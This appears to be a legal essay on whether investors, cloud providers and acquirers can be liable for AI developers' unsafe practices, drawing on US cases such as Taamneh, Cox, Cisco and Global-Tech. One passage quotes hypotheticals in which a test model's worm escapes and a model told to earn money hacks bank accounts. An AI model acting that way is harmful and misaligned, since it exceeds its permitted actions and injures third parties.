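# What investors, cloud suppliers and acquirers must know to be responsible for unsafe AI development

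## Who backs AI developers, and what it means in law to know

An AI developer, meaning a company that trains and releases AI models or products built on them, depends on outside backers. Investors give it money, cloud companies rent it the computing power to run its models, and sometimes a larger firm buys it. When a developer's carelessness hurts someone, the injured person normally sues the developer. But a company can pay damages only out of what it has, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, and some backers have far more money than the developer.

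A backer's liability for unsafe AI development depends largely on what it knew. Much of the law on this subject comes from American courts, which give "know" several meanings. A backer that read the failed test results is in a different legal position from one that should have asked for them but didn't.

### What each kind of backer sees

An investor first sees a pitch with slides, a demonstration, financial projections and answers to the questions it thought to ask. The developer chooses most of this material. After the investor puts money in, the contract may give it information rights (a right to regular reports), a seat on the board, or an observer's seat without a vote.

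A cloud supplier sees contracts, bills, computing use and requests for technical support. A bill shows how many chips ran and for how long, but little about whether anyone tested the result.

An acquirer can learn more about a developer than an investor or cloud supplier can. During due diligence, the investigation before a deal, its lawyers and engineers can go through the developer's internal files, including test results, complaints and emails. But the acquirer arrives late, when the product may have been on sale for years.

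In the largest partnerships, the same company is both investor and cloud supplier. The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, ordered five companies to hand over information about three such partnerships. The resulting staff study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), put the publicly reported investments at $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of that money on the investor's cloud services. Some of the companies' internal documents described an eventual purchase of the developer as possible.

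These backers had access to much more than billing information. In at least one partnership, the cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. Others gave access to model specifications, development methods, and the processes for testing and deploying models. At least one let employees work inside the partner company, and one firm called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical information. Developers also met regularly with their suppliers' technical staff to resolve problems. Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024. When it gave up the seat, a spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI and mentioned regular stakeholder meetings that would cover safety and security.

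Access to the testing process probably matters most here, because an engineer who knows the usual steps can notice when one is missing. But the FTC staff were studying competition and did not ask whether anyone at a cloud company had noticed a missing step. They also anonymised many details, so it is often unclear which partnership had which term. They warned against assuming that smaller deals look the same. Even a very large stake can come with little formal power. Amazon and Google, for example, reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic.

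### What counts as an unsafe practice

Unsafe AI development ranges from mild cases, such as a company shortening the testing of a consumer chatbot to meet a launch date, to severe ones, such as managers ignoring their own researchers' warnings that a model could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack.

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three cases in between. In the first, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without checking how criminals might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a worm. They think the developer would plausibly be liable in all three under existing law.

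None of the cases depends on a rule written for AI. In May 2024, the United States had little if any regulation of frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose models). Some states have since passed laws, but few unsafe practices are unlawful in themselves yet. Liability usually comes after an injury, if a judge or jury decides that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Breaking a safety statute is powerful evidence of that failure, and ignoring an industry standard also counts heavily. But courts have ruled on very few cases against developers of general-purpose models, and states may well disagree about whether a developer is liable for a criminal's misuse of its model. So when a backer learns of an unsafe practice, it often cannot look up whether the practice is illegal.

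### The scale of mental states

Suppose a start-up sells a chatbot that answers parents' questions about children's medicines. It planned to test doses for six weeks, but tests for only four days so that it can launch before a rival. The chatbot then recommends an adult dose for a toddler, who ends up in hospital. A venture fund paid for the launch. The start-up's wrong is selling a dangerously defective product, and the fund's legal position depends on the state of mind of the partner who handled the investment.

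| Mental state | Meaning | The fund's partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Wanting the wrong to happen | Wants the defective chatbot on sale, and pays on condition that the start-up launches it unrepaired |
| Actual knowledge | Being aware of the wrong itself | Has read test results showing adult doses for toddlers, and knows the launch is going ahead |
| Willful blindness | Believing a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation | Hears that the results are terrible, believes it, and tells the start-up not to send them |
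| Reckless disregard | Being aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway | Has heard nothing about results, but knows about the four days, sees the danger and pays |
| Constructive knowledge | What a reasonable person in the same position would have known | Never thought about testing, although the four-day schedule was in the board papers |
| None (liability without fault) | State of mind is irrelevant | May have been careful throughout |

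The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) set out most of this scale in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a prosecution for making threats. Purpose is the most blameworthy mental state and the hardest to prove. Knowledge comes next, and courts do not often need to distinguish the two. Four justices illustrated the difference in *Borden v. United States* (2021). A driver who aims his car at a neighbor he hates acts with purpose. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his way and keeps going acts with knowledge, even though he would have preferred a clear road.

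The gap between knowledge and recklessness is bigger, because a reckless person is aware of a risk but not that harm is practically certain. Negligence, which ranks below recklessness and matches constructive knowledge, depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed rather than on what the partner actually thought. Willful blindness is hard to place on this scale because the person really does lack confirmation. Prosecutors can still use it in some cases to establish a guilty state of mind, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability.

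Liability without fault applies only to certain activities and products. A company that stores explosives in a town, for example, may have to pay for the damage from an explosion no matter how careful it was. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Product liability is a more likely route to such liability, although in many states it mixes strict rules with ones closer to negligence.

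Product liability could extend to a backer that supplies part of the product. If a cloud company had licensed a defective model to the medicine start-up, it might be liable as the maker of a component. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let a claim of this kind against Google go forward. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the chatbot app Character.AI, killed himself. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, an early request to end a case, so it assumed that her allegations were true.

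A fund that only supplied money has no component to answer for. A plaintiff would have to prove something about what it knew.

### Four things a backer might know

The table leaves out a second question: knowledge of what? The fund's partner might know any of these:

- that chatbots sometimes give false medical answers
- that this start-up cut its tests from six weeks to four days
- that selling the chatbot after so little testing breaks a legal duty
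- that the chatbot is already hurting children

Nearly everyone in the industry knows that AI is risky, so if that knowledge were enough for liability, every backer of a chatbot company would be liable whenever a chatbot did harm. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similarly broad theory in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the family of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies for helping the terrorist group ISIS. The Court accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's enterprise, but it required knowing and substantial help with the attack itself.

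Backers much less often know that a particular developer skips precautions, and plaintiffs have to find evidence of that knowledge in test plans, board papers and messages. They often start with evidence about the technology and ask the court to infer that the backer knew what the developer was doing. Garcia pointed to research by Google employees on the dangers of Google's own language models, one of which she said was the basis for Character.AI. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that this could support a plausible inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies, the app's maker, was distributing a defective product. Knowing that a model is risky is quite different from knowing that another company's product is defective, and Garcia would have had to prove at trial that Google knew the latter.

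For most crimes, the backer does not have to know that the practice is illegal. Just Security explains that a person acts "knowingly" if they are aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, even if they do not know it is a crime. Some regulatory offenses, such as those under export controls, do require the person to know that the act is unlawful. Civil liability is less clear for AI. A plaintiff must show that the helper knew of the "underlying violation", but when the violation is a failure to take reasonable care, nobody has officially found one until a court rules. The fund could therefore argue that it knew the schedule but did not know the schedule was unreasonable. This argument is weaker if an industry standard specifies how long such tests should take, and weaker still if the start-up's own engineers had objected in writing.

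Proof that a backer knew harm was occurring is the strongest evidence, but a plaintiff does not always need it. In *Taamneh* the U.S. Supreme Court noted that a helper need not know every detail of the wrongdoer's plan, and can be liable for other wrongs that were a foreseeable risk of the intended one. The fund could therefore be liable without having heard of this toddler. Injury reports matter more when a backer keeps helping after reading them, because it can no longer defend its help by saying it expected the product to be safe.

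### Aiding and abetting

Aiding and abetting means knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrong, which makes the helper liable too. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida listed three elements of the civil claim:

1. The main wrongdoer committed a violation.
2. The alleged helper knew of that violation.
3. The helper gave substantial assistance in committing it.

This rule requires actual knowledge. Negligence and recklessness are not enough, so the fund's partner who knew only about the four days of testing would escape liability despite having seen the danger. Ignoring a red flag, a warning sign that would lead a careful person to ask questions, is not enough either.

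Plaintiffs rarely have a confession, but they can prove actual knowledge with circumstantial evidence. In a case the court relied on, the plaintiffs alleged that Wells Fargo's investigators had looked into a fraudster's accounts and quickly concluded that there was unusual activity, and that an internal report contained numerous entries on the accounts. An appeals court held that these allegations could show the bank knew of the fraud. Similar evidence against the fund would be an email in which its technical adviser discusses the failed dosing tests.

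Substantial assistance is help that contributes enough to the wrong for the helper to share liability. Routine services on ordinary terms do not qualify. Judges weigh several factors, including how much help was given and for how long. In *Taamneh*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that courts often accept weaker proof of assistance when the proof of knowledge is strong, and the reverse. A plaintiff must connect an investor's money or a supplier's chips to the wrong, even if the developer could not operate without them.

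The required mental state also changes with the area of law. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* that, under a 2026 ruling, an internet provider is liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. Some federal statutes allow no private aiding-and-abetting claims, including two on human rights abuses that the law firm White & Case discusses in *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*.

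Criminal prosecutors usually have to prove more. They need an underlying crime, which many unsafe AI practices are not, and typically proof that the helper acted with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. Just Security compares two prosecutions. In 2014 the Justice Department charged FedEx over deliveries for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that it kept shipping after repeated warnings from drug regulators and Congress, and even after pharmacy operators were convicted. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without giving a reason, but the judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove intent.

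By contrast, two officers of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution ads, pleaded guilty, and three others were convicted at trial. Its staff had rewritten ads to disguise what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderation. The main charge was not aiding and abetting, but it required a similar intent. On this comparison, a cloud company that rents the medicine start-up the same servers it rents to everyone else looks like FedEx, while one whose engineers help hide the failed tests from a regulator looks more like Backpage.

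The developer itself can face criminal charges on a lower standard. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives had known of the design flaw and disregarded it, but the jury acquitted the company.

### Why owning shares is not enough

Under limited liability, a shareholder can generally lose no more than it invested in a company. The company is a separate legal person, and the damages it owes are its own debt. For example, a fund that owns a fifth of the medicine start-up does not owe a fifth of the damages the start-up owes the toddler's family.

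Limited liability does not protect the fund from claims about its own conduct. If the fund aided and abetted the start-up's wrong, it would owe damages for that whether or not it held shares. A case against an investor is therefore normally about what the investor itself knew and did.

The exception is veil piercing, in which a court disregards the separation between a company and its owners. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out that state's test. The plaintiff must prove that the shareholder dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that the shareholder used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse injured the plaintiff. Owning and controlling the stock is not enough, so a board seat and substantial funding would fall well short. Funding can be relevant to domination, however. An earlier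 Florida ruling found "complete domination" where a parent company made payments essentially so that its subsidiary could cover bills as they came due. The plaintiff would still have to prove the improper purpose.

Garcia used the veil-piercing argument to bring Character Technologies' two founders before a Florida court. She alleged that they had set up the company to get around Google's safety protocols, then returned to Google and left a shell behind. The judge thought her allegations could conceivably support the theory, refused for the time being to dismiss the founders, and gave her 90 days to look for evidence.

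## The Supreme Court from Twitter to Cisco: when knowledge is not enough

Between 2023 and 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in four cases against plaintiffs who had sued companies for helping someone else do wrong. The defendants were social media platforms, gun makers, an internet provider, and the networking company Cisco. In each case the plaintiffs argued that the company knew how others were using what it sold. An AI backer facing a lawsuit is likely to cite all four rulings, but some would help it much more than others.

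### The burglar's bookkeeper

The Supreme Court's first ruling built on *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A burglar had killed a man during a break-in. The appeals court held the burglar's partner, who kept the books for his business in stolen goods, liable for the killing even though she did not know about it.

The D.C. Circuit surveyed the common law, the rules that courts build up case by case, and arrived at a test close to Florida's. Both require a wrongful act by the person helped, and knowing and substantial assistance with it. But the D.C. Circuit asked whether the defendant was generally aware of playing a part in something illegal or wrongful, while Florida requires actual knowledge of the violation itself.

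Knowingly helping the burglary business was enough to make the bookkeeper liable for the killing, because violence is a foreseeable risk of breaking into people's homes. The U.S. Supreme Court later described *Halberstam* as a case in which her role was so systematic and intentional that she had aided every act of the enterprise.

To decide whether help is substantial, the D.C. Circuit listed six factors:

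1. the nature of the act assisted
2. the amount of assistance
3. whether the defendant was present at the time
4. the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer
5. the defendant's state of mind
6. how long the assistance lasted

No single factor is decisive. For example, the court held the bookkeeper liable even though she was not present at the killing. It also warned against treating the list as fixed, and expected later judges to adapt it.

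*Halberstam* shows that a person can aid a wrong by doing ordinary work such as bookkeeping. This helps someone suing an AI backer, because lending money and renting out servers are ordinary work too. But the bookkeeper's client was in the business of burglary. Most AI developers run lawful businesses and do some things carelessly, so most of a backer's money or computing power goes to lawful work. A plaintiff would have to show how the backer's support contributed to the careless conduct.

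### Twitter and the nightclub attack

*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) applied *Halberstam* to companies with billions of users. In 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, which owns YouTube. The relatives relied on a 2016 amendment to the Antiterrorism Act that covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". Congress had named *Halberstam* as the framework for such claims.

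The family alleged that the companies helped ISIS in three ways. They let ISIS use their platforms as they let everyone else, their algorithms recommended ISIS content to users likely to be interested in it, and they took down too little even though they had known for years that ISIS was posting and recruiting there. The family did not allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan the attack.

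All nine justices ruled for the companies. They held that aiding and abetting requires conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in someone else's wrongdoing. Without that limit, a mail carrier who delivered a criminal's letters could be liable for the crime.

The trade-off between knowledge and assistance worked against the family because its complaint was mostly about what the companies had failed to do. For that kind of claim, the Court required a strong showing of both, and it found neither. The companies had treated ISIS with the same indifference as most of their users, and their algorithms matched any content with any user who seemed likely to want it.

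The family also had not identified any legal duty to cut off customers who use a service for illegal ends. The Court said that even if such a duty existed, breaching it would not have made such distant inaction knowing and substantial help with the attack. This is probably the most useful part of *Taamneh* for a cloud company, since plaintiffs will often argue that it should have stopped serving a careless developer. The Court also criticized the appeals court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS instead of asking whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with what ISIS did.

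The family alleged that Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos on YouTube and shared advertising revenue with the group. But they did not specify how much money ISIS received, how many accounts Google had approved or what the videos showed, so the Court would not treat the payments as substantial assistance. Someone suing an AI investor could usually find out the amount more easily, but would still have to show what the money paid for.

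Take the fund that paid for the launch of the medicine chatbot, and suppose that its partner had a board seat. On several of the six factors, the fund is more exposed than the platforms were:

| Factor | The platforms in *Taamneh* | The fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act assisted | A terrorist attack | The sale of a dangerously defective chatbot |
| Amount of help | Services open to everyone, with no alleged link to the attack | Money for the launch itself |
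| Presence | Absent | In the meeting that approved the launch |
| Relation | The same as with most users | Chose the start-up, negotiated terms and sits on its board |
| State of mind | Knew that ISIS used the platforms | Depends on what the partner had read |
| Duration | Several years | From the investment onward |

The fund's best argument is that participating in a wrong means wanting it to succeed. An accomplice to a terrorist attack wants the attack to succeed, but nobody at the start-up wants a toddler to get the wrong dose, so it is odd to say that the fund helped the injury succeed. The plaintiff would likely answer that the wrong was the sale of a defective product, and that the fund wanted that sale to succeed. This answer is much stronger if the partner had read the failed dosing tests than if the partner had only heard that testing was short.

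Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion but called it "narrow in important respects" (Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*). She added that different allegations and evidence could lead to a different result.

### Gun makers and their dealers

Two years later, the Court considered companies that were one step further from the crime. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor, according to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*. CBS News reported that Mexico accused the companies of knowingly helping dealers sell guns illegally to straw purchasers, who buy guns on behalf of someone else, and alleged that traffickers then took the guns to Mexican drug cartels.

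A federal statute blocks most lawsuits against gun makers. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) explains that a company can still be sued if it "knowingly violated" a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm (closely enough connected to it for liability). Mexico argued that the manufacturers had broken the law by aiding and abetting the dealers' crimes. On June 5, 2025, the Supreme Court held unanimously, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, that the complaint did not plausibly allege this (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*).

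In a separate opinion, Jackson said that Mexico had not identified the dealers who committed the crimes or tied its claims to particular violations of law. In her view, its complaint was about practices across the whole gun industry that were lawful in themselves. *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) quotes her as writing that Mexico was faulting the industry for "practices that legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit."

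A manufacturer can know that some dealers supply criminals without knowing which sales are illegal. If it supplies all its dealers in the same way, it has not joined in any particular crime. A cloud company is in a similar position if it knows only that some of its AI customers skip safety tests. Its legal position gets worse once it knows which customer skipped which test and gives that customer extra help.

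Backers will probably also quote Jackson's line about practices that nobody has prohibited, since few unsafe AI practices are unlawful in themselves. But Mexico needed to show a knowing violation of a statute to overcome the gun industry's special legal protection. AI companies have no equivalent protection, and an ordinary negligence claim against a developer does not require a statutory violation.

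### Cox and the 163,000 notices

The platforms and gun makers could say they knew of no particular wrong they were helping with. That was harder for Cox Communications, an internet provider with millions of customers. Sony and other music companies had sent it more than 163,000 notices of copyright infringement, according to MSK's *Supreme Court Holds That ISP Is Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). The notices linked illegal file sharing to specific subscribers' internet addresses. Cox issued warnings and suspended some accounts, but it kept serving certain subscribers after repeated notices.

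In 2019 a federal jury in Virginia awarded the music companies $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each of more than 10,000 works, according to Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, set the award aside and ordered a new decision on damages. But it upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to its subscribers' infringement, because Cox had supplied internet access knowing the recipients would use it to infringe.

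On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that finding as well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a company is liable for contributing to someone else's copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Proof that the company knew which customers were infringing is not enough. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Cox could not be liable "merely for failing to terminate Internet service to infringing accounts", as Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reported.

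This was a large change. For more than 50 years, federal appeals courts had held companies liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) concludes that the majority seems to have rejected that standard. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) says that the opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'" and could create uncertainty in other areas of intellectual property, but it also cautions critics against losing sight of the bigger picture.

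Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because it had not intended to help its subscribers infringe. But she saw no good reason to limit liability to inducement and tailored services. The Court's earlier copyright cases had left room for other common-law theories, including aiding and abetting, and she would have kept that possibility open.

Sotomayor's other objection was about incentives. In 1998 Congress created safe harbors, which protect a company from liability if it takes specified steps, including adopting and reasonably carrying out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. (Cox had already lost this protection because its policy was inadequate.) Sotomayor argued that internet providers have little reason to take these steps if they no longer face a realistic risk of liability. Thomas replied that the safe harbors are only a defense and do not make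 anyone liable. He is right about the law, but that does not answer Sotomayor's point about incentives. A safe harbor for backers that check a developer's safety tests would have the same weakness, because a backer with nothing to fear from a lawsuit would gain little legal protection by checking.

*Cox* also reduces the legal risk of reading infringement notices. An internet provider can now read every notice and carry on as before, so long as it does not encourage the infringement or design its service for it. In patent law, by contrast, a company that suspects infringement cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding confirmation. As Ochoa recounts, the Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) that inducing patent infringement requires knowledge that the acts infringe, but that willful blindness can take the place of knowledge.

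The ruling did not change vicarious liability, under which a company can be liable for a copyright infringement it did not know about if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The Fourth Circuit had cleared Cox on this claim because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. A backer that takes a share of a developer's revenue could not rely on the flat-fee argument.

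### Generic and tailored services

*Cox* made the distinction between generic and tailored services central to copyright law, but the idea is much older. In 1911 the Supreme Court held a film company liable for public showings of its unauthorized film of the novel *Ben-Hur*. The company had only sold copies, but it had advertised them for that use. The Court contrasted the company with a liquor seller who merely supposes that the buyer will use the liquor unlawfully.

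The tests in *Cox* come from two earlier cases. In 1984 the Court ruled that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders that some owners used to copy television programs illegally, because the recorders also had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, a distributor of file-sharing software, because a seller that encourages unlawful uses of a product can be liable even if the product also has lawful ones. Grokster's software could in theory be used to share any kind of file, but the company had marketed it to former users of Napster, an earlier service known for pirated music.

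Computing power looks much more like the video recorder. A developer can use the same chips to train a well-tested model or an untested one. The test in *Cox* is whether a service is tailored to the wrongful act, not to the customer. Large cloud suppliers build special systems for particular AI developers, and a plaintiff might call these tailored, but a computing cluster designed for one developer still has an obvious lawful use. Software that removed dosing complaints from the records before an auditor saw them would be much closer to a service tailored to a wrongful act.

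Money is even more generic than computing power, so a claim against an investor is more likely to rest on inducement. Suppose the medicine start-up's fund offers more money if the chatbot launches by June. The deadline alone probably wouldn't count as inducement, because the start-up could meet it by hiring more testers. An email from the partner telling the founders to drop the dosing tests to meet the deadline would be more likely to count.

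In *Taamneh*, the Court drew a similar distinction when it noted that ISIS got no special treatment. But that was only part of the analysis, and the provider of a generic service could still be liable if the other evidence was strong enough. After *Cox*, a company that provides a generic service and does not encourage infringement isn't liable for contributory copyright infringement, however much it knows about the infringement.

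### Cisco and the surveillance system

If tailoring decides these cases, Cisco should have faced a serious risk of liability. The plaintiffs were practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, and relatives of practitioners. They alleged Cisco had helped the Chinese government find, detain and torture people for their beliefs. The case ended on a motion to dismiss, so no court tested the evidence.

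The justices' opinions, which the defense contractor CACI Premier Technology (2026) attached to a brief in its own case, describe the plaintiffs' allegations. The Chinese Communist Party allegedly wanted a national system for tracking Falun Gong members online, which Chinese engineers could not build at the time. Cisco's chief executive met China's president and expressed support for the campaign against Falun Gong. Internal files called practitioners "viruses", and marketing material promised to adapt the technology to the campaign's goals. According to the plaintiffs, Cisco's engineers in the United States then built a system that analyzed patterns of internet activity to identify individual practitioners. The company upgraded and expanded the system, and later added video surveillance that could work with facial recognition.

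The plaintiffs had sued Cisco under two human rights statutes. On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco based on what claims those statutes allow. It did not decide whether Cisco had knowingly provided substantial help.

The first was the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear lawsuits by foreigners over violations of international law but does not list which violations people can sue for. In 2004 the Court said that judges could recognize new claims in rare cases and with great caution. Six justices now ruled that out. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that creating claims is Congress's job and that such lawsuits can interfere with foreign policy. The majority left in place only three kinds of claim familiar in the eighteenth century: piracy, offenses against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Since courts could not create a claim for torture, they could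 not hold anyone liable under the statute for aiding it either.

The second statute was the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, under which one plaintiff, a U.S. citizen, had sued two Cisco executives. The act allows claims against a person who "subjects" someone to torture, and does not mention aiding and abetting. The majority rejected aiding-and-abetting claims under the act, relying on *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), which had refused to allow them under a securities fraud law that did not mention them either. Jackson and Kagan agreed with this result, so the vote on the torture statute was 8–1. But Jackson rejected the idea that Congress must use the words "aid" and "abet", and would have treated their absence as one consideration among several.

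Sotomayor dissented on both statutes. On the first, she accused the majority of overruling the 2004 decision without admitting it, and Kagan and Jackson joined the main parts of her dissent. Sotomayor thought judges could deal with foreign policy problems case by case. In this case, Congress and the executive branch had repeatedly condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and China had filed no objection to the lawsuit. She also doubted that courts needed protection from a flood of claims, citing a study that found only about 300 lawsuits under the Alien Tort Statute in its history up to 2022.

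Sotomayor was alone in her view of the torture statute. Her dissent argued that a person who consciously and culpably participates in torture, in the *Taamneh* sense, does "subject" the victim to it. One example was a company that sets up a torture chamber and supplies all the tools. On this reading, *Taamneh* supports liability for a supplier that knowingly builds something for a wrongful use.

The appeals court had let the claims against Cisco go ahead because it held that a helper needed only knowledge, not purpose, to be liable, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cisco petitions Supreme Court to review ruling on surveillance case*. The Supreme Court did not say whether that was right. So a lawyer for an AI backer can cite *Cisco* to show that these two statutes do not allow claims for aiding torture, but not to show that building a custom system for a known abuser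 is innocent.

Other defendants are already trying to use the ruling. In July 2026, CACI Premier Technology asked an appeals court to throw out a judgment against it over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. A jury had found it liable because its employees allegedly conspired with soldiers who tortured detainees. CACI argued that under *Cisco* the court had no power to hear the claims, even after a jury verdict.

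### What binds a state court

Most people injured by an AI product would sue under state law, for negligence or a defective product, and would add a state aiding-and-abetting claim against the backer. Each state's highest court has final authority over that state's law, which federal courts must also apply when they hear such cases. The Supreme Court's readings of federal statutes do not bind state or federal courts on what state law requires.

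*Taamneh* is the most persuasive of the four rulings. It interprets a terrorism statute, but the justices based their interpretation on the common law, which is also the source of state aiding-and-abetting rules. The federal court in Florida has already used it in the case against Google over Character.AI. State judges can still require more or less than *Taamneh* does. State law on the subject may also vary. Sotomayor's *Cisco* dissent noted that the Supreme Court in *Central Bank* thought it "uncertain" whether aiding and abetting had deep roots in state common law.

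*Smith & Wesson* is less helpful because Mexico had to show that the manufacturers were accomplices to crimes, which a plaintiff with a civil claim against an AI backer does not have to do. The ruling is most persuasive against a plaintiff who cannot name the developer or the unsafe practice that the backer supposedly helped with.

*Cox* is binding in copyright cases, including those about AI. On the day of the decision, Meta told the court about it in Entrepreneur Media's copyright lawsuit against the company, according to Banner Witcoff (2026). Outside copyright, courts have less reason to follow *Cox*'s rule that knowledge is never enough. Thomas was unwilling to extend copyright liability beyond the Court's precedents because Congress had not written any such liability into the Copyright Act. That reason does not apply to a state court that already recognizes civil aiding and abetting.

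*Cisco* has almost no bearing on a state negligence claim, but it could matter a great deal to any future federal law on AI safety. Suppose Congress required developers to test their models and let injured people sue over violations, but did not mention those who help. After *Central Bank* and *Cisco*, a backer could argue that it is not liable under the law for aiding and abetting, even if it knew that the developer had skipped the tests. Congress would need to cover backers in the text to make them liable. It could also set a lower standard than actual knowledge, as it has in some statutes that cover people who should have known.

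## Two investors held responsible: the Azerbaijan oil bribes and the South Bay clinics

Two other American cases are about investors rather than companies that supplied products or services. In 2009 a federal jury in New York convicted Frederic Bourke, who had put money into a plan to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company with the help of bribes. In 2021 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that a jury could find the private equity firm H.I.G. liable for false bills from a chain of mental health clinics it controlled. H.I.G. then settled, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

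Prosecutors argued that Bourke either knew about the bribes or had made sure not to find out. The second possibility is called willful blindness, and the modern test for it comes from a patent dispute over deep fryers.

### The copied deep fryer

In the late 1980s SEB, a French appliance maker, invented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. It obtained a US patent in 1991. Six years later the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Because SEB had made that fryer for a foreign market, it carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed anyone's patent, but did not tell him that the design was a copy. He failed to find SEB's patent and gave Pentalpha a favorable opinion.

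SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and two other companies to infringe the patent. Pentalpha replied that it had not known about the patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had gone to court. The Supreme Court held that willful blindness was enough. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) gave two requirements:

1. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists.
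2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The Court thought a jury could easily find both. Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually have no US patent markings. The company had researched the market and thought SEB's fryer was good enough to copy. The most damaging evidence was that Sham had not told the lawyer the fryer was a copy. Alito could think of no motive for this except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

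Hiring an expert does not protect a company that hides the key fact from the expert. If the fund backing the medicine start-up paid for an outside safety review but hid the four-day test schedule from the reviewer, a clean report could become evidence against the fund.

Recklessness requires neither of these things. A reckless person may know of a risk that is well below a high probability, and need not have done anything to stay ignorant. The appeals court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk" that SEB had a patent. Alito rejected that test, although he thought the evidence against Pentalpha was strong enough to satisfy the stricter one.

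He did not say how likely something must be to count as highly probable. This leaves many AI cases unclear, because someone can think a model might be dangerous without thinking that it probably is. Suppose the fund's partner thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the chatbot recommends dangerous doses, and refuses to look at the results. The partner may well be reckless, but it would be hard to call this willful blindness. A partner who is nearly sure of the defect but never gets around to asking might not be willfully blind either, because they took no deliberate step to avoid the answer.

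Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and judges should not broaden a statute by analogy. He argued that someone can think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not. Kennedy also doubted that people who avoid the truth are always as blameworthy as people who know it. He compared a lawyer who knowingly lets a client commit perjury with one who avoids learning that the client is lying, and suggested that the second lawyer's blame might depend on the reasons for not finding out.

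Some backers could have respectable reasons for refusing to see test results. A fund with stakes in two rival developers, for example, might refuse to see either one's results to protect trade secrets. Alito's requirements do not mention motive, so it isn't clear that this reason would help a fund that also believed the tests had gone badly.

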